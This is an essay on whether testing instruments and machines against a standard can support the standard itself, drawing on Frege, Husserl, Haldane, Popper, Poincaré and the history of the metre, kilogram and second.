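# Testing a Standard and Testing What Conforms to It: Clocks, Thermometers and Reasoning Machines

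## Checking a device and checking its standard

A watch that gains four seconds a day against a reference clock runs fast by that clock's standard. People routinely test instruments and machines this way, comparing a device with a standard and adjusting or discarding the device if it disagrees. Whether the standard is the right one is a separate question, and philosophers, logicians and historians of measurement have long disagreed about whether observation can answer it. The dispute covers units of time, temperature scales, the rules of arithmetic and logic, and more recently the stored answers engineers use to score artificial intelligence systems.

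Suppose a watchmaker sets a watch by a clock at noon on Monday and finds it four seconds ahead at noon on Tuesday. She now knows that the two rates differ by about 46 parts in a million, and she can predict a gap of two minutes after a month. The readings fit equally well with the clock losing four seconds a day against the watch, so they do not show which of the two is faulty. She blames the watch because she had already accepted the clock as her reference. She may have excellent grounds for that, but they do not come from the readings. The readings also do not show whether the standard behind the clock ought to define the time. The same watch would gain on a sundial in December and lose on it in September, because the interval from one solar noon to the next varies over the year, by up to about half a minute either side of 24 hours.

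Testing a thermometer works the same way. If it shows 101.5 °C in a bath that a reference instrument measures at 100 °C, it reads high, but the comparison does not establish whether the scale was a good choice. Similarly, a calculator that returns 54 for 7 × 8 is wrong, and its error is no evidence against arithmetic. Even an ordinary calculator also depends on a choice of rule that its users may not notice. If 2 + 3 × 4 is entered on a simple four-function model, the display will usually show 20, because the machine carries out each operation as it comes. A scientific calculator multiplies first and shows 14. Neither is broken, and inspecting the circuits would not reveal which convention a calculator ought to follow.

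### Norms, conformity and malfunction

A *norm*, or standard, is a rule that fixes which outputs, readings or inferences count as correct. A device *conforms* to a norm when its behaviour agrees with it, whatever the cause. A stopped clock conforms for an instant twice a day. In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) observes that a program trained on labelled examples to caption pictures conforms to the norm by which English speakers call a tiger a tiger, because training has pushed its outputs towards the labels. Schlangen contrasts this with taking part in a norm. A speaker can offer the norm as a reason, appeal to it when challenged, and ask whether she should accept its authority.

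Questioning a standard's authority means questioning the *correctness* of the norm, or whether it is the one people ought to use. Courts sometimes have to decide this. Schlangen cites Nix v. Hedden, in which the US Supreme Court held in 1893 that tomatoes count as vegetables for tax purposes, although biologically they fit better under fruit. A machine that sorted tomatoes with fruit would follow the botanists' norm rather than the tax collectors', but examining the machine would not have helped the judges decide which norm to use.

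A device *malfunctions* when its behaviour departs from the norm that applies to it and the fault lies with the device, not the norm. This implies that a piece of metal or plastic "ought" to do something, which some philosophers find hard to accept because they think only people have reasons to act. Krist Vaesen defends this ordinary way of talking in a paper for van de Poel and Kroes's collection *Technology and Normativity* (2006). Someone who says that a dropped pen "ought" to fall is only making a prediction, and nobody would call it a bad pen if it hung in the air. But a pen that releases no ink is a bad pen, so saying that it "ought" to release ink expresses a judgement about the pen.

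What we predict a device will do can conflict with what we think it ought to do. A driver who sees that her parked car's headlights are dim predicts that the car will not start, but still thinks it ought to. Vaesen also argues against the suggestion that every such "ought" is a complaint about some engineer, since a worn-out car malfunctions even though its designer did nothing wrong. He concedes that these cases may not be decisive, and claims only that talk of norms for artefacts makes better sense of what engineers do. That is enough here, because all that matters for testing is that nobody can call a device faulty without already having a norm for it.

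### Which side gives way

When a planet departs from a proposed law of nature, astronomers look for the fault in the law or in something they left out of their calculations, not in the planet. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the early nineteenth century, they kept Newton's law, searched for an unseen body and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed, but no unseen body turned up, and Einstein's law eventually replaced Newton's. When a calculator departs from arithmetic, however, we blame the calculator. This difference in where people put the blame is the asymmetry of fault.

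In a lecture that the Gifford Archives publish as *On Norms In General*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished different senses of the word "law". Laws of nature are descriptions, which scientists correct when nature disagrees with them, whereas laws of the state are prescriptions, and when people break them the authorities try first to correct the people. The laws of logic do not fit comfortably in either group, because they do not describe how people actually think and no ruler issues them as commands. Von Wright suggested that they provide a standard for judging whether someone thinks correctly, much as the rules of chess determine which moves are correct. He also gave the obvious reply that a player who breaks the rules of chess offends only against chess, while someone who reasons against the laws of logic comes into conflict with the truth. He granted that there is something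 in this reply, but thought it far from obvious what.

Elizabeth Anscombe gave a simpler example of the asymmetry, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry *Intention*. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes into it. The two lists may match word for word, but if either list differs from what is in the basket, the shopper changes the basket, while the detective changes his list. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

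One and the same definition can serve as either kind of list, as Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, showed with a short program. The program takes two whole numbers, divides one by the other and keeps the remainder, then repeats the step with the divisor and the remainder until nothing is left over. From 48 and 18 it gets the remainders 12, 6 and 0, and returns 6. Beside it Turner sets a definition: z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if z divides both and is the biggest number that does. The program agrees with the definition if, for all x, y and z,

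P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z),

where P(x, y, z) means that the program returns z when given x and y.

Suppose the program returns 3 for 48 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6. An engineer who has adopted the definition as a *specification*, the written norm against which she judges the program, keeps the definition and repairs the program. Another person, who does not know the programming language, found the program's text on a scrap of paper, tried it on a few inputs and guessed that it computes greatest common divisors. For him the definition is a theory of what the program does, so he gives up his guess and leaves the program as it is. Both have the same formula and the same output, so where the fault lies depends not on the test data but on the role each of them gave the definition beforehand.

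Even the engineer's verdict requires assumptions. Turner points out that every run of a program also depends on the compiler, the operating system and the hardware, and a wrong answer could come from any of them. The engineer has to assume that the rest of the system works correctly before she can blame the program.

The roles can also change over time. Software developers interview their clients and draft a description of what the clients want. At first the description is a hypothesis, which the developers revise when they find they have misunderstood. Once it is stable, they adopt it as the specification and judge programs by it. Turner describes this change in Wittgenstein's phrase, as an empirical proposition that has "hardened into a rule". *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that engineers still revise a specification when physical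 laws or costs prevent them from building the system, or when it turns out to misstate what the clients intended. A norm can therefore change, but the asymmetry of fault means that a mismatch between device and norm is not, by itself, a reason to change the norm.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks a product against its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification is what was needed. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* cites the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 phrased these as two questions: "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?"

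A product can be built well to its specification and still fail badly because the specification is poor. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, describes an order-processing project whose programmers did excellent structured programming, working down from a statement of the system's purpose on which they had spent too little effort. The finished system was slower, more error-prone and more frustrating than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced. Boehm also reports that project requirements changed by an average of 25% during development at IBM's Santa Teresa software organisation, which produced roughly a million instructions a year.

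The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone app meant to filter out annoying calls from call centres. The specification might require the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update the list every few days and block any caller on it. An app could meet this specification and still let through a call centre that changes its number every morning. Alan Turing drew a similar distinction in 1950, between errors of functioning, which come from faulty machinery, and errors of conclusion. According to the encyclopedia, errors of conclusion can arise when a program correctly follows a specification that fails to express what its users required.

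Measurement scientists use "verification" and "validation" a little differently. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines verification in *VIM3 2.44 verification* as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". It defines validation in *VIM3 2.45 validation* as "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". Validation therefore includes verification and adds a condition. The committee's example is a procedure that laboratories ordinarily use to measure nitrogen in water. They may also validate it for human serum, since a procedure that works for water may not work for serum.

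Validation tests a standard against an intended use, but it takes that use as given, so it does not provide a routine answer to the philosophical question. Boehm's order-processing system was a failure because the company wanted orders to go through quickly and without mistakes, and nobody disputed that aim. For a rule of logic, it is much harder to name a use that everyone accepts and that does not already depend on the rule. Even when people agree on a use, someone can still ask whether they ought to pursue it.

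### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals would argue about what is the case and then, without warning, start to assert what ought to be. He wanted to know how they had deduced the one from the other. Philosophers have taken this to mean that an "ought" does not follow from an "is" alone. We could learn a good deal about calculators by observing them return 56 for 7 × 8 a million times, but it would not follow that anyone ought to multiply that way.

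An added premise about what someone wants can close the gap between a fact and an "ought". Von Wright's lecture gives the example, "If you want to make the hut habitable you ought to heat it." This advice rests on the fact that an unheated hut will not be habitable, which anyone can check by spending a night there. But the fact gives a reason to heat the hut only to someone who wants to live in it.

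Hume's point is about deduction, but most scientific evidence supports a conclusion without entailing it. Perhaps the behaviour of devices could likewise make it more probable that a norm is right without proving it. A short calculation shows when behaviour could count as evidence for a norm.

Let C be the claim that the device conforms to norm N, let R be the claim that N is the right norm, and let E be the behaviour the testers observe. E does not prove C, because a test samples only some of the possible inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Edsger Dijkstra's dictum that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A finite run of behaviour also fits many norms besides N, a difficulty set aside for now.

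Make two assumptions. E depends on R only through C: once it is settled whether the device conforms, the rightness of the norm makes no further difference to what the testers see. This is plausible for a calculator, whose display depends on its circuits and its keys. And C and R are independent, so that the device is no more likely to conform if N is right than if N is wrong. Then

P(E given R) = P(E given C) × P(C given R) + P(E given not-C) × P(not-C given R)

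= P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given not-C) × P(not-C) = P(E).

The first line uses the assumption that R works only through C, and the second uses independence. By Bayes' theorem, P(R given E) = P(R) × P(E given R) / P(E). Since P(E given R) equals P(E), they cancel, leaving P(R given E) = P(R). The test result is therefore evidence about the device, but it doesn't change the probability of R.

If we drop independence and keep the other assumption, the difference that R makes to the observations is a product:

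P(E given R) − P(E given not-R) = [P(E given C) − P(E given not-C)] × [P(C given R) − P(C given not-R)].

The left-hand bracket measures how well the test distinguishes a conforming device from a nonconforming one. The right-hand bracket measures how strongly conformity is associated with the norm being right. If the right-hand bracket is zero, the product is zero however good the test is, so testing the device more carefully cannot make up for the lack of association.

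Suppose P(R) = 0.5, P(C given R) = 0.9 and P(C given not-R) = 0.5. The overall probability of conformity is then 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7, so learning that the device conforms raises P(R) from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.7, or about 0.64. Learning that it does not conform lowers P(R) to 0.05 / 0.3, or about 0.17. The effect is smaller with an imperfect test. If conforming devices pass 95% of the time and nonconforming devices pass 20% of the time, a pass raises P(R) only to about 0.60.

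The result in this example depends entirely on the gap between 0.9 and 0.5, which did not come from the readings. The gap is the *bridge premise*, an added assumption that lets evidence of conformity count for or against the norm itself. Someone might defend it by arguing that people abandon devices built to bad rules, so the devices still in use tend to conform to good ones. Someone else might answer that manufacturers build to whatever norm is in force, right or wrong, which makes the two figures equal and returns R to 0.5. If people tend to adopt poor norms because machines satisfy them easily, the correlation is negative and conformity counts against the norm.

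The other assumption can fail too. The users of Boehm's order-processing system saw late orders and mistakes as well as whether the system matched its specification. Those problems are direct evidence about the specification if a good one would have led to fewer of them. The users again had to supply that premise themselves.

Four positions on whether observation can test a standard differ in how they treat the bridge premise. The most restrictive holds that there is no such premise, because how machines behave is a separate matter from how one ought to reason, and so no finding about a machine changes the probability of a law of reasoning. Those who hold that people lay standards down rather than discover them object to the calculation itself, since they think R is neither true nor false and therefore has no probability. Others hold that testers never test C alone but always together with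 R, so a surprising reading may lead them to correct either the instrument or the standard. Finally, some philosophers base the premise on success. If ships reach port more often under right rules of navigation than under wrong ones, then a safe arrival is evidence for the rules that the navigator used.

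## The view that facts about machines cannot support laws of reasoning

Many nineteenth-century philosophers took logic to be a branch of psychology. They reasoned that logic is about correct thinking and thinking happens in minds, so the way to learn the laws of logic is to study minds. John Stuart Mill held that the theoretical foundations of logic come entirely from psychology, and the German philosopher Theodor Lipps called logic a physics of thinking. Their critics named this position *psychologism*, the thesis that laws of logic are laws of how minds work. If psychologism were true, we could test a law of logic by observation, as we test a law of memory, and people who regularly reasoned otherwise would be evidence against it. Gottlob Frege and Edmund Husserl, two mathematicians who turned to philosophy, gave the best-known defence of the opposite view, that no finding about a mind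 or a machine can support a law of reasoning.

### Laws of truth and laws of belief

In the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege separated the laws of truth from the laws of taking things to be true. An example of the second kind is that people accept a weak argument more readily if they already like its conclusion. Psychologists discovered this by watching people, and they would withdraw the claim if people stopped behaving that way. But no change in what people accept could make a statement and its denial true together. In Frege's own example, if it is true that he was writing in his room on 13 July 1893 while the wind howled outside, it remains true even if everybody later thinks it false.

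Frege then imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. A psychological logician could only note that they think one way and we think another. Frege wanted to know who was right, and said he would call their thinking a previously unknown kind of madness. He blamed the beings rather than the laws of logic, just as people blame a calculator when it departs from arithmetic.

Frege thought that the laws of logic describe truth rather than thinkers. They also prescribe how to think, but he did not regard them as commands. He pointed out that any law stating what is so, including the laws of geometry and physics, prescribes how to think if one wants to think truly. Logical laws are special only because they are the most general, so they apply to thinking about any subject. Von Wright found it hard to class logical laws as either descriptions or prescriptions, whereas Frege took them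 to be both.

### Husserl's calculating machine

Husserl made the longer case in his *Prolegomena to Pure Logic* (1900). Kant had said that psychology deals with how we think and logic with how we ought to think. Lipps replied that every "ought" rests on an "is", because what someone should do is whatever in fact leads to the goal. Husserl thought Lipps and the other psychologists had the better argument. He argued that a norm of the form "An A should be B" always contains the theoretical claim that only an A that is B has the qualities we count as good. Von Wright's advice about heating the hut has the same structure. So the gap between "is" and "ought" does not refute psychologism, and Husserl had to show that the truths underlying the norms of logic are not truths about minds.

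In section 22 of the book, Husserl challenges the idea that correct thinking is what minds do when nothing disturbs them, and that custom, passion and inclination cause the errors. He asks his readers to imagine an ideal person whose every thought proceeds as logic requires. Some psychological laws must explain why she thinks as she does, but Husserl says these are not the laws of logic, and he uses a calculating machine to illustrate the difference.

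A clerk uses a crank to work a box of toothed wheels that shows 27, and adds 15. The units wheel turns five places, from 7 to 2, and as it passes from 9 to 0 a pin pushes the tens wheel on by one. The tens wheel also moves one place for the 1 in 15, so the machine shows 42. Every movement follows from the shape of the parts and the force on the crank. The result also agrees with arithmetic, but a mechanic explaining why the tens wheel moved will talk about the pin, not the sum. If the pin has snapped, the machine shows 32, and the same laws of mechanics explain that result just as well.

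Husserl added that a causal explanation requires the starting position of the parts, while a judgement of correctness does not. He thought the psychologistic logicians had missed all this because they confused a law with somebody's judging that the law holds. The judging is an event with effects, since a clerk who remembers the rule for carrying will correct her sum. Because of this confusion, the logicians thought that the law itself caused thoughts. But even a law of nature is not one of the causes whose connection it states, and on Husserl's account a law of logic does not state a causal connection at all.

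### Exactness, certainty and existence

Husserl's other arguments are not equally good. One is that nobody can derive an exact law from a rough one. He complained that the psychological laws of his day, such as the association of ideas, were rough generalisations, while the syllogism called Barbara (all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C) is exact and has no exceptions. This argument depends on the state of psychology, which Husserl saw might improve.

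Husserl argued that even exact laws of nature rest on induction and are never more than probable. Astronomers' measurements support Newton's law of gravitation, but they equally support endlessly many formulas that differ from it by less than the error of the instruments. The syllogism Barbara states that if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, not merely that one may surmise this. Husserl added that if the standards of correct thinking were merely probable, the claim that they are probable would itself be only probable, and so on without end. An empiricist like Mill could answer that this begs the question. Mill thought the laws of logic were very well-confirmed generalisations, and our feeling certain of them does not prove him wrong.

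Husserl's argument about existence does not depend on certainty. Scientists can establish a law about minds only from facts about minds, so the case for it includes the claim that certain minds exist and behave in certain ways. But no such claim follows from the syllogism Barbara. Likewise, three books on a table outnumber two in a cupboard because 3 is greater than 2, and 3 would still be greater than 2 if there were no books. One objection is that nobody could have formulated the laws of logic without having a mind. Husserl replied that the fact that someone asserts the law implies that a mind exists, but the law itself does not. The same could be inferred from anyone asserting anything.

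Husserl tested the point on Mill's account of the law of contradiction. Mill traced the law to the observation that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other. Husserl asked whether anyone had checked this in hypnosis, delirium or insanity. Even if it holds for everyone, it is a law about which beliefs can coexist in one mind. If Anna believes on Monday that the bridge is open that day, and Ben believes on Friday that it was shut on Monday, the law of contradiction implies that at most one of them is right. The psychological law does not apply to them, because their beliefs are in different minds. The two laws are about different things, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

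### Haldane's chemistry

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane drew a much stronger conclusion from the contrast between physical and logical laws. In 1927 he wrote of his beliefs that, if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined them, "They may be sound chemically, but that does not make them sound logically." He concluded that he would then have no reason to think his beliefs true, including the belief that his brain consisted of atoms. Reppert (2023), in *Haldane vs. Haldane*, quotes the passage and traces what became of it. Haldane (1940), in *Why I am a Materialist*, recalled that at the time he had been a materialist only in the laboratory. He had worked out from the way dogs deal with hydrochloric acid that eating ammonium chloride would make his own body more acid, and it did. But he could not see what guaranteed that his thoughts were logical if they obeyed the laws of chemistry.

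The calculating machine is a counterexample to this argument. Its wheels obey mechanics and its sums are correct, so a process can follow physical laws and also be logically sound. Haldane came to agree, and retracted the argument in 1954 in an article called "I Repent an Error". According to Benjamin Fain's summary, which Reppert quotes, Haldane retracted it because computers act by the laws of physics and still fully obey the laws of logic, and a brain might do the same.

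Haldane had earlier tried a different answer. C. S. Lewis argued that nobody can trust thought unless a creative mind lies behind the universe. In *A Scientist Strikes Back*, an online collection of two essays against Lewis, Haldane replied that he believed thought leads to truth fairly often, but is not bound to. He pointed out that for over two thousand years educated people believed Euclid had proved several propositions that he had not. Haldane admitted that he had no better account of thought than Lewis had, and expected none until physiologists knew much more about brains.

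### Popper's revision

Karl Popper accepted that the computer defeats Haldane's argument as it stands, but thought he could repair it. His repair rests on a theory of language that he adopted from his teacher Karl Bühler and extended. He sets it out in the chapter that begins with *Four Materialist or Physicalist Positions*. An utterance can express the speaker's state and act as a signal that produces a response. A thermometer does both, since it "expresses" its own state and may signal that it is very cold. But people also describe things, truly or falsely, and argue, validly or invalidly. Popper held that a purely causal account of language covers only expression and signalling, so we cannot use it to distinguish a rational argument from propaganda or verbal intimidation, because all of them are sounds that change what people do.

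He allowed one borderline case, the thermograph, which records temperatures on paper and so describes them truly unless it breaks down. But saying that it has broken down already assumes a standard. Popper pressed this point in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, a dialogue between a physicalist, who thinks that only physical things exist, and an interactionist, who thinks that minds and abstract standards also exist and affect the physical world.

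The interactionist grants that a computer obeys both physics and logic, but adds that it does so because people used a great deal of logical theory to design it that way. The physicalist answers that natural selection and schooling have shaped brains in much the same way. The interactionist then asks what standard a computer or a brain fails to meet when it makes a mistake. The physicalist suggests that other computers or logic books provide the standard, but those can contain mistakes too. He then proposes the principles that nearly all logicians are disposed to accept. The interactionist asks whether logicians accept these principles because they are valid, or whether the principles are valid because logicians accept them. If the physicalist gives the first answer, he has admitted a standard that is not a disposition of anybody's brain.

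The physicalist next proposes to build a logical computer and *define* the standard as whatever relation holds between its inputs and outputs. The interactionist objects that this computer may break down too, and that one might as well choose a particular copy of a textbook as the standard, misprints included. He also argues that working logically is not a purely physical property, because two computers can follow the same logic however much they differ physically, and a tiny physical difference can make one of two nearly identical computers go wrong.

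As a last resort, the physicalist proposes calling an inference valid if it is useful. The interactionist replies that one can validly derive "All tables are tables" from a highly informative theory, and that this conclusion is true but useless. Valid inference always preserves truth but only sometimes preserves usefulness. The physicalist could say that logic is useful as a whole, even if some inferences are not, but Popper thought the physicalist was not entitled to say this, having denied that logic exists over and above particular ways of talking. This is the weakest step in the dialogue, because a habit of driving on the left is also useful as a whole, and its usefulness can be explained without an abstract object.

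Popper concluded that materialism may be true but that rational argument cannot support it. His reason was that the standards of argument look like an illusion from a materialist standpoint.

Popper also disagrees with Husserl, who held that an unbridgeable gulf separates logical laws from causes. Popper thought that logical standards have physical effects, through the people who grasp them, and he gave this as his reason for calling the standards real. If he is right, a working computer is partly an effect of the laws of logic and may be evidence of them, since effects are often evidence of their causes.

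### How much the arguments prove

Husserl's machine example shows that a law of arithmetic is not among the laws that govern how the machine's wheels move. This does not rule out that watching the wheels could give someone a reason to believe a law of arithmetic. A falling barometer is good evidence that rain is coming, even though it does not cause the rain. The step from "logical laws are not causal laws" to "observation cannot confirm logical laws" requires the further claim that no bridge premise is true.

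Popper's engineers might supply one, if they tend to believe in the right rules and to build machines that follow them. But then the evidence comes from the engineers. With R for the rightness of the norm and E for the machine's behaviour, as before, let D stand for what the designers believed about the norm. If R makes a difference to E only through D, then

P(R given E and D) = P(R given D).

Someone who already knows what the designers believed learns nothing more about R from their machine. Anyone else could find out what they believed by running the machine, but could learn the same from the manual. This is the most convincing form of the restrictive view, because it accepts that machines and norms are connected but denies that the machine provides independent evidence about the norms.

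The equation fails when a machine reveals something its designers did not know. Frege's own book contains an example. His fifth basic law implied, roughly, that the class of Fs is the same as the class of Gs exactly when every F is a G and every G is an F. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Frege's system allowed this class, so it contained a contradiction. Popper used the episode to argue that a theory can be inconsistent for years without any brain being in a state that registers the inconsistency.

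Suppose an engineer had built a machine in 1893 to print theorems from Frege's laws, and one day it printed a statement and later its denial. An inspection finds no fault in the machine. The engineer now has excellent evidence that the laws are bad, and she got it by observing a machine that conformed to them. Husserl could reply that the laws are bad because they lead to a contradiction, and that the printout is only how she learned of it. He drew a similar line between what leads a person to accept a law and what justifies it. That seems right as an account of why the laws are bad, but the engineer's question was whether to go on believing them, and the printout is relevant evidence for answering it.

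Observation of ordinary things can count against a rule of inference too. Popper's interactionist says that an inference is valid if and only if there is no counterexample, meaning an inference of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. Take the rule "all A are C, all B are C, so all A are B". All cats are animals and all dogs are animals, but anyone who has met a cat knows that it is not a dog. The rule is finished. An imaginary counterexample would have done equally well, though, and no number of successful cases would prove a rule valid, since the next case might go the other way. (Whether physics could ever give us grounds to revise a law of logic that has survived all this is a further dispute.)

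### Two accounts of one machine

Naturalists, who hold that minds and norms belong to the natural world that science studies, can accept nearly everything in Husserl's example. Physics explains why the machine shows 42, and arithmetic explains why 42 is right. These explanations don't compete, so a complete physics of the brain would not make anybody's reasoning unsound. Anscombe, who was not a naturalist, made a related point when she argued against Lewis in 1948 that we find out whether an argument is valid by examining it, whatever caused someone to produce it.

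The accounts of the machine's mechanics and of its correctness must be connected, or it would be a miracle that the machine so often gets its sums right. Theodor Adorno objected in 1956 that Husserl's comparison hides this connection. He argued that mechanics and correctness look unrelated only if one forgets that somebody had to build the machine from parts whose movements match the steps of a calculation. For example, the pin that carries the one is there because ten units make a ten.

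Husserl himself may have been closer to this position than his talk of a gulf suggests. Right after discussing the calculating machine, he remarks that our own "thought-machine" might well function similarly, except that insight in one stretch of thinking would have to recognise the results of another as correct. That insight could be the product of the same machine or a different one. In 1982 Hubert Dreyfus compared Husserl with Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking is computation over symbols, and more recent interpreters cite the thought-machine passage as evidence that Husserl already held a similar view in 1900. They are right that he saw no objection in principle. But he wrote "might" and "could" while arguing that the laws of logic would keep their separate status *whatever* turned out to cause our thoughts, so he was conceding as much as his opponents could ask for without agreeing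 with them.

### How anyone knows a law of logic

If facts about minds and machines do not support the laws of logic, something else must, or we have no reason to trust those laws. Husserl held that insight supports them. He argued that every proof relies on principles, and that if those principles always needed proof themselves, our proofs would be circular or never end. He concluded that there must be some principles we can simply see to be true. We may need an example to see this, such as a particular pair of premises, but the example only prompts the insight, and we do not infer the law from it.

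People have had what felt like insight and been wrong. Haldane's readers of Euclid thought they saw proofs that were not there. Frege put forward his fifth law as a law of pure logic, though he said in the foreword that any dispute would be about that one. After Russell's letter, he admitted that it had never been as obvious to him as the others. Husserl can reply that mistaken insight was never insight, but that is true by definition and does not help anyone tell the two apart beforehand.

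It is also unclear how insight could work, since Husserl's laws are timeless and have no effects, whereas brains respond to things that have effects. Paul Benacerraf posed this problem for mathematics in 1973, arguing that the better an account explains what makes mathematical statements true, the harder it tends to be to explain how we know them. Popper's standards do have effects in the world, but he had to give up the idea that physical events have only physical causes, an idea he acknowledged most physicists would accept without question.

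Frege made a more limited argument than Husserl did. He wrote that logic can justify one of its laws only by deriving it from another, and that where this is impossible, logic provides no justification. He neither disputed nor endorsed the claim that our nature compels us to accept the law of identity, the law that everything is the same as itself, because we could not think at all if we rejected it. He observed only that this would be a reason for our taking the law to be true, not a reason for its being true.

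## The view that standards are laid down: clocks and the second

Frege and Husserl defended laws that they took to hold whatever anyone decided, but an international conference fixed the length of the second in 1967 and could vote for another length at its next meeting. *Conventionalism* is the view that people lay standards down rather than discover them. On this view, the claim that a standard is right is neither true nor false, and no observation can make it more probable. Units of measurement are the best case for conventionalism. The second is also a good test of it, because the authorities have replaced its definition twice and we know a good deal about what people observed and then decided.

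### Poincaré on equal intervals

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked in "The Measure of Time" (1898) what it means to say that as much time passes between noon and one o'clock as between two and three. We cannot lay two hours side by side as we can two sticks, because the earlier hour is over before the later one begins, and we do not directly perceive that they are equal. To compare them, we need a device that repeats itself, and we have to assume that its repetitions take equal times.

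Physicists in Poincaré's day measured time with pendulums, which they corrected for temperature and air pressure. They corrected their best clocks by the stars, which cross the same line in the sky once per rotation of the Earth, so the Earth's rotation was the real standard. Yet some astronomers already believed that the tides were slowing this rotation. Poincaré argued that these astronomers had quietly adopted another definition of time, since they were saying that the standard itself ran slow. They assumed that Newton's laws and the conservation of energy hold, and measured time in whatever way made those laws true. Someone who measured time differently could keep every observation behind Newton's laws, but would have to write the laws in a more complicated form. Poincaré concluded that "there is not one way of measuring time more true than another", only a more convenient one.

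A little calculus shows where the complication comes from. Let t be the time on a clock for which Newton's law holds, so that a body of mass m under a force F obeys m d²x/dt² = F. Let a second clock show τ = f(t), where f′ is its rate against the first clock and f″ is how quickly that rate changes. Then

d²x/dt² = f′² d²x/dτ² + f″ dx/dτ,

and on the second clock Newton's law becomes

m (f′² d²x/dτ² + f″ dx/dτ) = F.

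If the second clock runs at a constant rate, f″ is zero and only the unit changes. If it gradually slows, f″ is negative, and a puck sliding on frictionless ice appears to speed up with nothing pushing it. Every other free body appears to speed up in the same proportion at the same moment. Anyone willing to accept this can keep the slowing clock as the standard.

It is also a fact, not a decision, that a single clock removes the extra term for all bodies. If the Moon had needed one clock and Mercury another, no choice of clock would have made mechanics simple.

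Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of physics, called choices of this kind *coordinative definitions* in *The Philosophy of Space and Time* (1928). An ordinary definition explains a word by other words, whereas a coordinative definition ties a concept to a physical thing or process, as in "successive turns of the Earth take equal times". He thought that the question whether two successive intervals are equal has no answer until someone lays down such a definition, after which anybody can find the answer by measuring. He also stressed that it is an empirical fact that several natural choices, such as swinging pendulums and freely moving bodies, lead to nearly the same measure of time.

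### The standard metre

From 1889 the metre was the distance between two lines on a platinum-iridium bar in a vault near Paris. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that this bar was the one thing nobody could say was a metre long or was not a metre long. Measuring a thing in metres meant comparing it with the bar, and nobody can compare the bar with itself. Wittgenstein did not mean that the bar had some extraordinary property.

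In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke thought Wittgenstein must be wrong. He asked why the bar isn't a metre long if it is 39.37 inches long. Kripke distinguished giving the meaning of "one metre" from fixing which length the phrase stands for. The people who adopted the bar used it to pick out a certain length, so they knew it was a metre long without measuring it. But it was still a contingent fact that the bar had that length, because if someone had heated it at that moment, it would have been longer than the length we call a metre.

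The history of the kilogram helps to decide between them. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept at the same site as the bar. When metrologists compared the cylinder with its official copies around 1990, they found that the copies had typically gained about 50 micrograms relative to it in a century. The cylinder still had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition, so Wittgenstein was right that no weighing could show it to be wrong in kilograms. But the cylinder may well have lost mass. In that case the Moon and everything else had become heavier in kilograms, although only the cylinder had changed. Kripke's account makes sense of this worry because it allows an object that fixes a unit to change. The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value of a constant of nature, and the cylinder's mass has to be measured like that of any other object.

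### From the Sun to the atom

Ancient astronomers observed that the time from one solar noon to the next varies. The differences add up over weeks, until a sundial is nearly 17 minutes off from a clock that runs evenly (Dickinson, 2026, *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'*). Astronomers decided to average the days over the year, and the second became 1/86,400 of the mean solar day. This definition assumed that the Earth turns evenly. In the 1670s John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, tested that assumption with two fine pendulum clocks and concluded that it was correct, but his clocks drifted by seconds a day and were too inaccurate to detect any unevenness.

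The first sign that the Earth's rotation was an unreliable clock came from the motion of the Moon. Edmond Halley suspected in 1695, from ancient records of eclipses, that the Moon had been speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained this in 1787 by a slow change in the shape of the Earth's orbit, but in 1853 John Couch Adams redid the calculation and found that Laplace's mechanism produced only about half the effect. Charles-Eugène Delaunay proposed in 1865 that the rest was only apparent, because the tides were slowing the Earth's rotation, which astronomers used to time the Moon.

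Dickinson estimates that the slowing lengthens the day by 2.3 milliseconds per century, and the error accumulates. If the day lengthens steadily, the average day over the first century is 1.15 milliseconds too long, which adds up to 42 seconds over 36,525 days. After T centuries the total is 42T² seconds, or more than four and a half hours after two thousand years. The total inferred from ancient eclipses is nearer three hours, because the Earth is still changing shape after the last ice age, which offsets part of the braking.

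Observations of the Moon alone could not show whether the irregularities came from the Moon's motion or the Earth's rotation. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones, the Astronomer Royal, compared the Moon with other bodies. If the Earth's rotation is ten seconds late, every body will seem to be ahead of its predicted place by the distance it covers in ten seconds. This is 5.5 arcseconds for the Moon (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), 1.7 for Mercury, 0.7 for Venus and 0.4 for the Sun. A force acting only on the Moon would not produce matching errors in the other bodies. Spencer Jones found that the irregularities did keep these proportions, in records going back to the seventeenth century. The Moon's long-term trend did not fit, because the tides change its orbit as well as the Earth's rotation. The shared error is the extra term in Newton's law, proportional to each body's speed, and it was very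 strong evidence that the Earth was an uneven clock by the standard of mechanics.

To keep the laws of motion simple, astronomers gave up the Earth's rotation as the standard of time. They could still have kept it and said that everything else in the solar system sometimes speeds up in unison. In 1952 the International Astronomical Union made official the astronomers' practice that Poincaré had described by adopting *ephemeris time*, the time that makes the equations of motion agree with the observed positions of the Sun, Moon and planets.

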